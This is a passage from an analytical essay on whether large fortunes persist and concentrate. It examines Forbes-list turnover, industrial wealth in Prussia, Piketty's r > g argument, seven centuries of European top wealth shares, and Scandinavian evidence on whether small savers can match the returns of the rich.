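Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, describe old fortunes as much less durable. Only 34 of the people on the 1982 list were still there in 2014, but the people on it were 62 on average in 1982, so many of the others had died. Counting heirs, 69 of the original 297 families remained, with 39% of the list's wealth. On average, the families on a given year's list owned less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later.

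Arnott and colleagues conclude that great fortunes quickly dissolve into the wider economy. But the 39% is a share of a rich list that was itself taking a growing share of national wealth, so a group can fall to 39% of the list without losing any of its share of the country's wealth. Using Zheng's figures, families whose share of national wealth rose from 0.9% to 1.1% would have gone from owning the whole list to owning about 39% of it. The two studies cover slightly different years and families, so the exact match is a coincidence.

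Their own estimate of how the 1982 families fared also resembles Zheng's. Including families that dropped out, the average fortune grew about sixfold in 32 years, or 5.9% a year. (The article describes its benchmark investment return as a real one, but the size of its other figures suggests that these growth rates are all before inflation.)

The evidence for decline is stronger for earlier fortunes. Arnott and colleagues tracked the wealth of the ten richest American families in each of 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968, relative to GDP per head, until the families disappeared from the lists. The 1918 group's relative wealth fell by 5.3% a year, halving about every 13 years. For the 1930, 1957 and 1968 groups, it halved every 10, 13 and 8 years respectively. Of 76 families on the old lists, only 29 ever had a descendant on the *Forbes* list.

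John D. Rockefeller's fortune in 1918 was nearly two million times GDP per head. In 2014 his grandson David, the only Rockefeller on the *Forbes* list, had about $3 billion, or about 51,000 times GDP per head, a fall of 97%. The fall was even greater as a share of GDP, because the population had grown. David would have needed over $300 billion to match his grandfather's 2% of GDP.

Dividing the estate could explain much of this apparent decline, because it lowers each heir's rank without reducing the family's total wealth. The family had 13 members on the 1982 list and has hundreds of living members, but the 97% figure includes only David's wealth. A relative with less than about $1.5 billion, the minimum for the 2014 list, would not appear on it.

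The half-lives have other problems. The ten richest families in any year include some whose fortunes are temporarily high, so a fall is likely even without mismanagement. Arnott and colleagues assumed that a family that dropped off one of the older lists had half the minimum wealth needed to appear. They call their assumptions generous, but a family that narrowly missed the list would have had almost twice that much. They also traced most heirs to the 1982 list by surname, which misses daughters' children whose names don't include the family surname.

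Rich families can also hide wealth, and some of the turnover on the lists comes from *Forbes* discovering old fortunes late. It missed the Bass family in 1982 and found them the next year with $2.5 billion. Arnott and colleagues suggest the first list overlooked about 6% of the wealth it should have included. Studies that start later, as Gomez's and Zheng's main estimates do, avoid most of this error.

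Arnott and colleagues count charitable giving, along with taxes and spending, as wealth returning to society. Taxes do take the money out of a family's control, but a donor who puts a billion dollars in a foundation and sits on its board still has a say in how it is used, and so keeps some flexible influence.

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* argues against Thomas Piketty, the economist who warned that inherited wealth would come to dominate. It appeared in a journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Arnott describes himself as a free-market libertarian, Bernstein as a registered Democrat and Wu as a centrist Republican. The counts of names are easy to check and broadly agree with Zheng's, but they don't settle whether turnover makes growing inequality less worrying, which is a political judgment.

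Most newcomers seem to have built the fortunes that put them on the list. Arnott and colleagues found that heirs made up only 10% of newcomers after 2005 and had 15% of newcomers' wealth. But someone whose parents paid for a good education and a first investment, and who then built a company, would count as having a new fortune. Newcomers could therefore have large advantages from birth, of the kind found in surname studies, even though few of them inherited their fortunes.

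### Industrial fortunes in Prussia

The Industrial Revolution also raised the top share and brought new people to the top. Rudolf Martin, a Prussian official, published a book naming about 8,000 Prussian millionaires and listing their wealth and income in 1908. He almost certainly had access to tax returns. *Industrialization, returns, inequality* (Albers, Kersting and Stieglitz, 2023) classifies the richest 500 by the source of their fortunes. More than 35% were industrialists, and only about 20% owned agricultural estates without coal under them.

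Industrialists earned an average return of just over 6% on their capital, while these landowners earned 4%. If an industrialist and a landowner started with equal fortunes and spent the same fraction of their wealth each year, a gap of two percentage points would make the industrialist's fortune 2.6 times as large as the landowner's after 50 years. Returns also varied more in industry. Carl Ziese, an engineer who owned a company that built warships, earned almost 16% a year from 1896 to 1908.

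Larger industrial fortunes earned higher returns because large factories produced more cheaply than small ones. Albers and colleagues estimate that an industrialist with 20 million marks earned an annual return about 0.84 percentage points higher than one with 7.4 million. The size of a landowner's fortune made no clear difference to returns. These figures are rough because they divide one year's income by wealth and leave out capital gains. Albers and colleagues think including capital gains would widen the gap between industry and land.

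A study of 575 Prussian counties tested whether industry caused wealth to concentrate, using wealth-tax records from 1914 to calculate the top 1%'s share in each county. Comparing industrial counties with farming ones directly could mislead, because places with rich merchants may have found it easier to build factories. The study therefore used only the differences in industrial employment that a county's distance from coal-bearing rock could predict. An increase of about 17 percentage points in industry's share of employment raised the top 1%'s share of wealth by 7.3 points, from an average of about 39%. The share held by the next 9% of households did not rise and, if anything, fell.

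*Industrialization, Wealth Concentration, and Elite Turnover* (Albers, Kersting and Stieglitz), a later version of the study, adds that nobles were less dominant among the richest in more industrial counties. Neither version follows individual families across the nineteenth century, because no comparable list exists from before industrialisation. Some of the industrialists of 1908 may have come from old landed or merchant families, so the sources of wealth probably changed more than the families who owned it.

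Albers and colleagues also simulated a century of industrialisation in which every family starts in the traditional sector. Families gradually move into industry, where returns are higher, and never move back. The top 1%'s share rose by 28 percentage points. Almost half of this came from the slow, one-way move combined with higher returns for larger industrial fortunes. But they chose the speed of the move to match the proportion of families in industry by 1914, so the simulation shows how much slow copying can raise the top share, but not why families were slow to copy.

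One reason may be that a landowner who wanted to invest in industry had few shares to buy. Most German companies were in private hands, and even joint-stock companies often had no shares on the market. Bertha Krupp, the richest person in Germany, had inherited every share in the Krupp steel company. A Prussian landowner could have bought a stake in it only if she chose to sell, though he could have sold his estate and built his own steelworks.

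### Why incumbents did not buy the new fortunes

Rich Americans after 1982 had better investment opportunities than Prussian landowners had. Arnott and colleagues calculate that a passive portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold between 1982 and 2014, or about 11% a year, if the investor spent nothing and paid no tax. The total wealth of the *Forbes* list grew by about 10% a year between 1982 and 2018. A family with such a portfolio could therefore have roughly kept pace with the whole list, newcomers included, only if spending, gifts and tax together took no more than about 1% of its wealth each year. Tax on interest and dividends alone could have taken that much.

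Investors also earned unusually high returns in this period. Share prices rose from about 16 times annual dividends to 52 times, an increase that can't continue indefinitely. When returns are closer to normal, an incumbent who wants to keep up with the newest fortunes has to own part of the companies that create them.

It is difficult for rich families to keep their share of wealth by investing in new companies, because founders get their shares before anyone else can buy them. Suppose a founder owns all of a new company and sells a quarter of it to investors for $5 million. If the company is later worth $20 billion, the founder has $15 billion and the early investors have $5 billion. Someone who buys shares then pays a price based on the full $20 billion valuation and can expect only an ordinary return. A rich family could have invested early, but it would have had to pick this company out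 of thousands or back a great many of them. Even if it had supplied all the outside money for every successful company of its time, most of the new wealth would have gone to the founders.

The economists Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas model an economy in which the people who will own future firms can't sell part of them in advance, so existing owners have no claim on those firms even if they hold every share on the market. In a similar model by Zheng, new business owners start with fast-growing firms that they can't sell, and they can borrow only a limited amount against future profits. Everyone else lends at the going interest rate, so incumbents' wealth grows more slowly than newcomers'. Inequality rises if newcomers arrive with more valuable firms or if incumbents' own firms grow faster, but the interest rate falls in the first case and rises in the second. Interest rates fell in the United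 States while top wealth shares rose, which fits the first case, although interest rates could have fallen for many other reasons.

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, estimate that corporate innovation has added about 2% a year to American household wealth since 1975, after research costs. Unlisted companies produced 16.5% of this value in 1979 and 38.9% in 2015. At the 2015 proportion, people who owned only listed companies would miss gains worth about 0.8% of household wealth each year. That alone would reduce their share of wealth by about a quarter over 36 years. Very rich families can usually invest in unlisted companies, so this mainly affects other savers, though neither group can buy the founder's own stake.

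Incumbents could have started companies themselves. Gomez found that the households entering the list tended to innovate more than those they displaced, and that most displacement happened within industries. Ignorance of new industries is therefore a poor explanation for the turnover, since many incumbents lost their places to competitors in fields they already knew.

A better explanation is that money buys only a limited number of attempts at founding a giant company. Suppose 400 such founders emerge in a generation from the 231 million Americans of 1982. According to Zheng, the average person on the *Forbes* list has three children, so the people on a single year's list have about 1,200 children in total. Even if each child were 100 times as likely as the average American to become one of the 400, the expected number of founders among them would be only about 0.2.

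Taylor's symmetry argument assumes that groups of the same size have the same prospects. The families on the 1986 list had 0.9% of American wealth, which made them a large group in the competition for investment returns. But they and their children were less than a thousandth of 1% of the population, so they were a very small group in the competition to found the next great company, and no strategy they could copy would have made them a larger one.

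## Whether wealth concentrates in peacetime when returns exceed growth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty argued that old fortunes in general tend to grow faster than the economy whenever nothing stops them. This can happen even while newcomers overtake the richest families. The heirs he describes hold ordinary investments rather than founding companies or picking winners. They live on part of the income and reinvest the rest, a strategy any owner of capital could copy.

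The argument that wealth concentrates in peacetime has four premises. The first is that the average annual return on wealth, r, exceeds the economy's annual growth rate, g. The second is that rich owners reinvest enough of that return for their fortunes to outgrow the economy. The third is that returns don't fall much as capital accumulates. The fourth is that only shocks such as wars, or deliberate policy, interrupt the concentration.

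### From returns to shares

A holder's share of wealth can fall even when the return on wealth (r) exceeds economic growth (g), because the share depends on how the reinvested part of the return compares with growth. Suppose r is 5%, the economy and total wealth both grow by 2% a year, and an heiress spends 40% of her return each year. Her fortune grows by 3% a year, so after a century her share is (1.03/1.02)^100, or about 2.65, times as large. If spending and tax together take 60% of the return, her share stays the same, and if they take 80%, it falls to 37% of what it was.

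The example assumes that other people's wealth grows more slowly than hers. If every owner reinvests 60% of a 5% return, total wealth also grows by 3% and nobody's share changes. Total wealth does rise relative to income, from five years' worth of income to about thirteen over the century. For wealth to concentrate, the rich must save a larger share of their income than others do or earn higher returns on what they own. Piketty (2025) writes in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* that r > g can account for very concentrated wealth only if unequal saving or unequal returns magnify it.

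A large group cannot keep up the heiress's pace for long. If it started with 40% of all wealth, and total wealth grew only as fast as the economy, it would own an impossible 106% after a century. Well before then, total wealth would have to grow faster than the economy, and owners would have to find uses for the extra capital.

Piketty estimates that the return on capital has exceeded economic growth for most of history. Capital usually earned 4% or 5% a year before tax, while economies grew by well under 1% a year until the Industrial Revolution. But after taxes and wartime losses, the return fell below growth for much of the 20th century.

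### Seven centuries of top shares

The economic historian Guido Alfani and his colleagues reconstructed the longest series of wealth shares from the property records of old Italian states. In *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history* (2017), Alfani combined these figures with Piketty's for France, Britain and Sweden. The 1950 figure below comes from *The top 10 percent through the ages* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of his later work.

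| Date and region | Share of wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|
| About 1340, Italian states | about 65% |
| After the Black Death, Italian states | about 45–50% |
| 1800, Italian states | 77% |
| 1810, France, Britain and Sweden | 82% |
| 1910, France, Britain and Sweden | about 90% |
| 1950, France, Britain and Sweden | 75% |
| 2010, France, Britain and Sweden | 64% |

The change of region around 1800 makes comparisons across that date rough, but the share grew at nearly the same pace before it (1550–1800) as after it (1810–1910). In *Inequality in history* (2024), Alfani concludes that inequality of wealth and income rose almost continuously for seven centuries, apart from the century or so after the Black Death and the period from 1914 to the mid-1970s. (His earlier article dates the latest rise from about 1950, which is hard to square with a fall from 75% to 64% between 1950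 and 2010.)

A small gap in growth rates was enough to produce this long rise. If the richest tenth had 48% of wealth in 1450 and 90% in 1910, their wealth outgrew everyone else's by an average of about half a percentage point a year. Families also moved in and out of the top tenth, and luck alone can concentrate wealth at any rate of growth. A rising top share is compatible with Piketty's argument but doesn't establish it.

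Florence's economy stagnated from the early 16th century and Venice's declined after 1630, but inequality kept rising in both states. This partly fits the argument, because a low g makes it easier for fortunes to outgrow the economy, but Alfani blames taxes for much of the rise. In the Republic of Venice around 1550, the poorest tenth paid between 5.4% and 6% of their income to the central state, while the richest twentieth paid between 3.9% and 4.4%. By 1750, after two centuries of rising military costs, these shares had reached about 10% and 7%, making it harder for poor households to save.

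The fall in the 20th century was steeper at the very top. In *Wealth and History*, Waldenström (2021) finds that the richest 1% in six Western countries owned 50% to 70% of private wealth around 1910 and 20% to 30% in the 1970s. Their share has since stayed near that level in Europe but climbed to almost 40% in the United States.

### War and plague as levellers

The historian Walter Scheidel thinks that peace itself favours concentration. He argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have significantly reduced inequality over thousands of years. He names four kinds: mass-mobilisation warfare, transformative revolutions, state collapse, and catastrophic plagues.

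The Black Death of 1347–52 is his best case before the 20th century. It killed about half of Europe's population, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Many survivors inherited more property than they could use, and most families divided estates among several heirs, so much land came up for sale when more people could afford it. In Toulouse, the Gini index of wealth inequality (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one household owning everything) fell from about 0.75 in 1335 to 0.61 in 1398.

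Another plague killed about 35% of northern Italy's population in 1630, but inequality there kept rising. Alfani explains this partly by rich families' adoption of the *fideicommissum*, a form of entail that protected their fortunes. Tuscans rarely used it before the Black Death, but it was common there by the second half of the 15th century. Rich families had therefore copied this protection from one another, and most of them had it in place by 1630.

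Wages didn't rise after the plague of 1630 either. Northern Europe had largely escaped it, and Italian merchants who were already losing to Dutch competition took the crisis as a sign that their dominance was over. They moved their money from manufacturing into land, which reduced the demand for workers and concentrated landownership further.

Most wars before the 20th century also failed to reduce wealth inequality, and they raised taxes that fell hardest on the poor. The only one known to have reduced it is the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Germany's Gini index fell from just under 0.68 around 1600 to 0.59 by 1700. Alfani and his co-authors compared Germany with the Sabaudian State in north-western Italy, which had similar plagues but saw little of the war, and concluded that war caused most of the German decline.

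The world wars destroyed far more. Japan had lost a quarter of its physical capital by September 1945. Inflation ruined people who held bonds. In France it averaged 13% a year from 1913 to 1950, which left a fixed sum with about 1% of its original purchasing power. Alfani also reports an estimate by Cummins that the First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties and 38% of the wealth of the general population. If the second figure is roughly the national average, the dynasties lost about a third of their share of British wealth. The Second World War wiped out 26% and 16%, respectively, which reduced the dynasties' remaining share by about an eighth.

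War could also enrich people at the top. The richest 1% of Germans received 18% of national income in 1914 and 23% in 1917, before their share dropped to about 11% in the 1920s. The lasting fall in top shares came partly from taxation. With millions of men conscripted, the left could argue that the state should conscript capital too. Britain's top rate of income tax was below 10% just before the First World War and reached 97.5% in 1945.

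Wealth inequality fell broadly only twice in seven centuries, so Scheidel's rule rests on few cases with good wealth data. Alfani's comparisons suggest that a catastrophe levels wealth only where wages, inheritance customs or taxes make that possible. He adds that the financial crisis of 2008, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine did not reverse the recent rise in inequality, although all three caused far less death and destruction than the earlier catastrophes.

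### Homes and pensions

A group's share can fall even while its wealth grows, and Waldenström argues that much of the 20th-century decline in elite shares happened this way. In 1910, most wealth was farming estates and business fortunes. Homes and funded pensions, which millions of ordinary households own, rose from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three quarters today.

Waldenström traces this wealth to political reforms, wider schooling and stronger labour rights in the early 20th century, which raised ordinary earnings and gave more people access to mortgages. He gives wars and taxes a secondary role, noting that wealth followed a similar path in countries that stayed out of both world wars, such as Sweden. But Sweden taxed its rich heavily after 1945, so its example casts more doubt on the importance of wartime destruction than on that of taxes.

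Sources disagree about when the richest tenth's share of wealth fell. Waldenström says that it was fairly stable until 1950, with households just below the top 1% doing most of the catching up, and that it fell once homeownership spread further. That would mean homes and pensions explain most of the fall. But the figures that Alfani takes from Piketty show the top tenth losing 15 percentage points between 1910 and 1950, when wars, inflation and new taxes were most severe.

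Broader ownership also can't explain why British peers became poorer in real terms, not just relative to everyone else. It seems likely that shocks and taxes shrank many of the largest fortunes, and that other people's savings then kept the top share low after the shocks had passed.

Waldenström also tries counting future state pensions and other social insurance as wealth. This lowers the modern share of the top 1% from 35% to 20% in the United States and from 20% to 10% in Sweden. The broader measure is useful for comparing living standards in old age, but it is a poor measure of flexible influence because nobody can sell a state pension, leave it to a grandchild or use it to buy a newspaper. Adding wealth hidden offshore raises the top share, by about a fifth in Spain.

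### How far American top shares have risen

Most American estimates start with tax returns, which record income from wealth but not wealth itself. Researchers divide each kind of income by an assumed rate of return. If bonds pay 1%, someone who reports $1 million in interest must own $100 million in bonds. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used this method to show a steep rise in wealth at the top.

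Estimates of top wealth depend heavily on the assumed return. Smith, Zidar and Zwick, in *Top Wealth in America*, found that people at the top have recently earned about 3.5 times the average interest rate, because they hold riskier and higher-yielding assets. At a return of 3.5%, $1 million of interest implies only about $29 million of wealth. An earlier version, *Top Wealth in the United States*, put the top 0.1%'s share of wealth at about 15%, compared with more than 20% when everyone is assumed to earn the same return.

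Smith and colleagues find in their published estimates that the top 1% owned 33.7% of American wealth in 2016, up 6.6 points since 1989. The top 0.1% owned 15.7%, up 4.6 points, and the top 0.01% owned 7.1%, up 2.9 points. The top 1%'s share grew by about 0.8% a year, close to the heiress's rate, although many people at the very top had new fortunes.

Saez and Zucman say in *Top Wealth in America: A Reexamination* that their estimates now differ substantially from those of Smith and colleagues only for the top 0.01%. Using company filings with the stock-market regulator, they argue that Smith and colleagues had underestimated billionaires' shareholdings by a factor of 2.1. Both sides accept that top wealth shares have risen, so the disagreement is mainly about how much wealth a few thousand households control.

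The trend in incomes is more contested. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate that top income shares have risen much less since 1980 than Piketty, Saez and Zucman found, and that they have hardly changed once taxes and government transfers are included. Much of the difference comes from how each team allocates income that doesn't appear on tax returns. Even if Auten and Splinter are right, wealth could have become more concentrated, for instance because share prices rose faster than incomes.

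### Whether returns fall as capital accumulates

If every owner reinvests heavily, capital becomes abundant and each extra machine may earn less. The size of the drop depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 (capital and labour are gross substitutes) and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1 (they are gross complements).

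Suppose capital receives 30% of income and earns a 5% return, and owners then accumulate twice as much capital per worker as the technology of the time would normally call for. In the standard formula, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, capital's share rises to 35% and the return falls to about 3.7%. If the elasticity is 0.6, capital's share falls to 21% and the return to about 2.1%. An heiress who reinvests 60% of her return needs a return of at least 3.3% to keep up with 2% growth, so her share would still rise in the first case but shrink in the second.

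Most estimates are closer to the second case. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) analysed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example, that range gives a return between 1.5% and 2.8%, which is too low for the heiress. In *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9. The average fell to 0.3 after they corrected for journals publishing some results more readily than others, and for differences in data and method. Both surveys put the elasticity below 1, though their figures differ considerably.

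Trammell gives other reasons to think that labour has been a bottleneck. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would be an odd priority if capital could easily replace it. And if capital could replace labour, better technology should have made growth accelerate, because machines could build more machines without more workers. But the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

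Piketty's evidence that capital and labour are substitutes came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell replies that governments regulated capital unusually strictly in those years. He also cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who thinks Piketty's figures are misleading because they don't deal properly with depreciation and housing.

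Depreciation matters because owners can spend or reinvest only what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose a machine that costs 100 brings in 12 a year and loses 5 in value, for a net return of 7. If competition from new machines reduces the 12 to 9, the gross return falls by a quarter, but the net return falls to 4, a drop of more than 40%. Housing matters because a house provides shelter without workers to operate it, so a boom in house prices can look like evidence that capital is replacing labour. According to Trammell, once Rognlie adjusts for depreciation, housing and the changing prices of capital goods, the capital stock and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions in both countries.

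Estimates of total wealth also support Piketty less than they once did. He and Zucman estimated that European private wealth before 1914 was worth six to eight years of national income, as one might expect after a century of untaxed accumulation. Newer studies that Waldenström surveys put it at about five years, no higher than in the United States. The British estimate fell from about seven years to four and a half, partly because the older figures included southern Ireland's wealth but not its income. Capital's share of income has been fairly stable since 1950, even though wealth has risen sharply relative to income.

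Estimates of substitution concern productive capital, whereas wealth also includes land and the market value of existing assets. House prices can double without anyone building a house, so falling returns on new machines don't prevent wealth from growing. Nor does a lower r for everyone stop people who save more from gaining on those who save less. What the evidence does undermine is the idea that owners as a class can keep raising their share of income just by reinvesting. One owner who does so gains on the others, but when they all copy her, the return falls and workers gain through higher wages. (Trammell expects full automation to remove this limit.)

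### How lower returns can create larger fortunes

A fall in the rate of return, r, may slow the growth of heirs' wealth while helping founders. In *Wealth Inequality in a Low Rate Environment* (2024), Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant model an economy in which founders sell shares to fund growth and later live off diversified investments. The wealth of these retired founders, called rentiers, grows at r minus the fraction they consume, as in Piketty's argument. Founders gain when r falls, because investors who accept a lower return will pay more for a stake.

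In one numerical example, a young company must raise 40% of its size in new money each year. When investors require a 5% return, the company is worth twice its size, so the founder sells a fifth of it each year to raise the money. When they require 3%, the company is worth 3.3 times its size and she sells only 12%. If the business keeps thriving, her wealth grows by 34% a year instead of 26%. The wealth of a rentier who consumes 4% of it each year grows by 1% a year when the return is 5% and shrinks by 1% when it is 3%.

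As a result, inequality at the top follows a U-shape as the interest rate changes. At high rates, rentiers make up the top of the distribution, and a lower rate reduces inequality. When rates are low enough for founders to reach the top, a further fall increases inequality.

Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant then studied the companies of the 100 richest Americans. During their ownership, the companies had on average raised more money from shareholders than they paid out, which is the condition for cheap finance to help. The required return on wealth fell by about two percentage points between 1985 and 2015, and they estimate that this explains roughly 40% of the rise in inequality at the top. The estimate leaves out some ways lower rates could affect the rest of the economy, but even a much smaller effect would mean that top shares rose partly because r fell, which is hard to reconcile with explaining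 the recent American rise by r > g.

### Institutions and Piketty's reply

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson objected to the search for a law of this kind. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015), they argued that institutions and politics determine how technology develops and who gains from it. Comparing countries over time, they found little sign that the top 1%'s income share rises when the gap between r and g is wider. A top share can also miss most of what is happening between the groups in a society. Acemoglu and Robinson pointed out that the top 1%'s share followed broadly similar paths in Sweden and South Africa during the 20th century, although Sweden built a welfare state while South Africa imposed apartheid.

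Piketty now concedes much of this, or would say that he never denied it. In his 2025 article, he writes that inequality is "determined for the most part by political and institutional factors". He still counts r > g among the powerful forces that push wealth towards the top, but says that equally powerful institutions can counteract it. His example is the progressive income tax, which economists dismissed as unrealistic a little over a century ago. He gives much of the credit for such institutions to strikes, revolts and mass political movements. He also treats the two world wars partly as results of the inequality that preceded them, rather than simply as outside accidents that interrupted accumulation.

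He also describes a long movement towards equality since the late 18th century. This is plausible for legal status and political rights, since the period includes the abolition of slavery and the spread of the vote. For wealth it is true only from 1914, because in his own figures the richest tenth's share was still rising for most of the century before.

The restatement is easier to defend than the version most readers took from the book, but it predicts less. If institutions determine how much of r the rich can keep, we can't forecast a family's share over the next century from r and g alone. An owner who reinvests 60% of a 5% return will increase their share of wealth only while voters, governments and armies leave that return alone.

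## Whether other savers can copy the investments of the rich

Higher returns on large fortunes would count against the strategy-stealing assumption only if small savers couldn't earn the same returns. Some of the difference may be a reward for risk. Shares earn more than bank deposits on average because they can lose half their value in a crash, and most people with savings can choose to take that risk. If savers could copy one another freely, returns might still rise with wealth, but not after adjusting for risk.

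### Swedish fortunes and market risk

Swedish registers used to list what every resident owned and owed, down to individual bank accounts, shares and houses. In *Rich Pickings?*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) used these records for 2000–2007 and added estimates for pensions and unlisted companies.

Eight years is too short to measure average returns directly. If a portfolio's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its eight-year average can easily be 7 points too high or too low. Bach and colleagues instead measured how much each asset moved with the stock market, house prices and a few other common influences, which takes much less data. They combined these measurements with the average returns on those influences over more than 30 years to estimate each asset's expected return. For example, Swedish shares earned 8.7% a year more than Treasury bills between 1983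 and 2016, so an asset that moves half as much as the Swedish market, and is unrelated to the other influences, has an expected return of about 4.35% a year above bills.

| Position in the wealth ranking | Expected yearly return on net wealth, above Treasury bills | Standard deviation | Expected logarithmic return, above Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th–50th percentile | 4.5% | 13% | 3.1% |
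| 95th–97.5th percentile | 5.6% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 99th–99.5th percentile | 6.6% | 17% | 4.7% |
| Top 0.01% | 8.3% | 33% | 3.0% |

The richest 0.01% could expect annual returns 3.8 percentage points higher than households in the middle, or roughly 2.6 points higher after personal taxes. They kept about 95% of their assets in shares, commercial property and unlisted companies. Households in the middle had about half of their assets in pensions and most of the rest in their homes and bank accounts.

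The last column accounts for how volatility reduces compound growth, so it better indicates how a typical fortune in each group will grow over many years. By that measure, the richest households do no better than those in the middle. Their group's average wealth can still grow faster, because a few very lucky members raise it. A saver who copied one of the richest households exactly, with most of his money in one or two private companies, would raise his expected share of wealth but would probably end up with less than if he had spread the same risk more widely.

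To look for skill, Bach and colleagues compared each group's returns in 2001–2008 with those of a passive portfolio with the same risks. The richest 0.01% earned 0.17 points a year less than the passive portfolio, and the middle group earned 0.12 points more. On financial assets alone, the richest beat the passive portfolio by 0.54 points a year, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from the middle group's result. Eight years of data can't rule out an advantage of that size, which would increase a holder's share by about 70% over a century.

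Swedish twins tended to have similar expected returns, which suggests that genes or upbringing influence how people invest. But the richer twin in a pair tended to have the higher expected return, and the link between wealth and expected return was as strong as among Swedes in general. So family background doesn't explain why the rich take more risk. Wealth may make people more willing to take risks, or one twin may have become richer by taking them.

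### Norwegian fortunes and insured deposits

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) puts more weight on skill. In Norwegian tax records for 2004–2015, people at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th.

Most of this gap comes from debt. The study divides a person's investment income, minus interest payments, by the value of their assets. Someone with 1,000 kroner in the bank and a loan of 4,000 at 5% pays 200 in interest, so their return is about −20%. When people were ranked by financial wealth and only the return on financial assets was counted, the gap between the same percentiles was only 1.6 percentage points. Above the 20th percentile, where people own more than they owe, the return on net worth rises steadily with wealth. It rises faster in the richest fifth, mainly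 because of private companies.

Norwegian bank deposits are a cleaner test of copying because the state insures them up to 2 million kroner, so a higher interest rate can't be a reward for risk. Fagereng and colleagues found that an account twice as large paid about 0.26 percentage points more. Some people also earned persistently higher rates on deposits of the same size, partly because they chose banks that paid more, as more educated people tended to do. Anyone can copy the choice of bank, but a small saver can't get the rate for large deposits without pooling money with others.

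Knowledge also seems to raise the return on wealth as a whole. Among Norwegians with similar wealth and similar kinds of assets, those with a degree in economics or business earned an annual return about 0.73 percentage points higher than those who had only finished secondary school. Fagereng and colleagues calculate that someone who saves the same amount every year for 40 years would retire with about 25% more at the higher return. People who chose these degrees may already have been better with money, so other savers might not gain as much by studying the same subjects.

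Parents pass on little of whatever produces high returns. If one father's return ranks ten percentiles above another's, his child's return ranks only about 1.6 percentiles higher on average. The link is even weaker among fathers with the highest returns, so a family can't count on the founder's children earning similar returns.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies value private companies, which dominate the largest fortunes in both countries, differently. Fagereng and colleagues divided a company's profits by the value its owner reported for tax. If a company worth 100 earns 8 but its owner reports a value of 50, its return appears to be 16% instead of 8%. Bach and colleagues estimated values from the share prices of listed companies in the same industry. When Fagereng and colleagues tried a similar method, returns still rose with wealth but were lower at the very top.

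The Swedish method may err in the other direction, because it ties the estimated value of a private company to the stock market. It may therefore miss the success of an owner who has built something that doesn't appear in the accounts, such as a valuable reputation. Fagereng and colleagues also object that it gives everyone who holds an asset the same expected return, even if some bought it at a better time.

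Norwegians also own few shares. Their direct holdings of listed shares and funds averaged 7.6% of GDP between 1995 and 2018, compared with 34.3% in Sweden, so market risk can explain less of the difference in returns there. The deposit results are good evidence that size and knowledge bring some extra return without extra risk, but only tenths of a percentage point. The gap in returns between the middle and the top is much larger in Sweden, and most of it looks like a reward for risk. How much skill contributes to the returns on private companies remains unsettled.

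### Universities and foundations

Piketty's evidence that size raises returns comes from American university endowments. Trammell reports that the largest endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with an endowment's initial size. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

American foundations show a similar pattern in 28 years of tax records. Bach and colleagues found that foundations worth between $100,000 and $1 million earned 3.0% a year above the risk-free rate, while those worth more than $5 billion earned 4.3% above it. If both reinvested everything, a dollar in the large foundation would be worth about 40% more after 28 years than a dollar in the small one.

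But the large foundations also took more risk. When the American stock market rose or fell by 10%, their assets moved by about 5.5%, compared with 3.9% for the small ones. Per unit of market risk, both groups earned about the same, so a small foundation could have matched the large ones by buying more shares. University endowments may differ from foundations, and Piketty may be right that the largest endowments have better managers, but their higher returns don't establish this without an adjustment for risk.

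### What keeps small savers out

Investment advice has a large fixed cost. If a good team costs $1 million a year and adds one percentage point to returns, it earns an extra $100 million a year on a fortune of $10 billion but only $100,000 on one of $10 million. The owner of the smaller fortune would lose money by hiring it.

Minimum investments have a similar effect. A private fund with a $1 million minimum excludes most savers, and it is a poor choice even for someone with $2 million, who would have to put half their money in one fund. An investor with $200 million can spread their money across dozens of such funds.

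Private investments are also hard to sell, so a family that may need its savings during unemployment can't safely lock them up for ten years. To account for the difficulty of selling, Fagereng and colleagues followed the Swedish study in one of their estimates and took 25% off the value of a private company's non-financial assets. Investors who can wait may therefore be able to buy at a substantial discount.

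Even savers with enough money often can't buy control of a private company, because the owner can refuse to sell. In Norway, such companies made up 85% of the assets of the richest 0.01%. Weighted by value, private companies returned 10.4% a year on average, compared with 4.2% for shares, funds and other risky financial assets. But the median return was only about 0.5%, so most of the gains came from a minority of very successful businesses.

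Some investments depend on information that loses its value when it spreads. Suppose an investor discovers that a share priced at 80 is worth 100. If she buys at 80 and others then copy her until the price reaches 100, she gains 25%, but anyone who buys after that gets only an ordinary return. Others can easily copy her strategy, but most of the profit has gone by the time they know about it.

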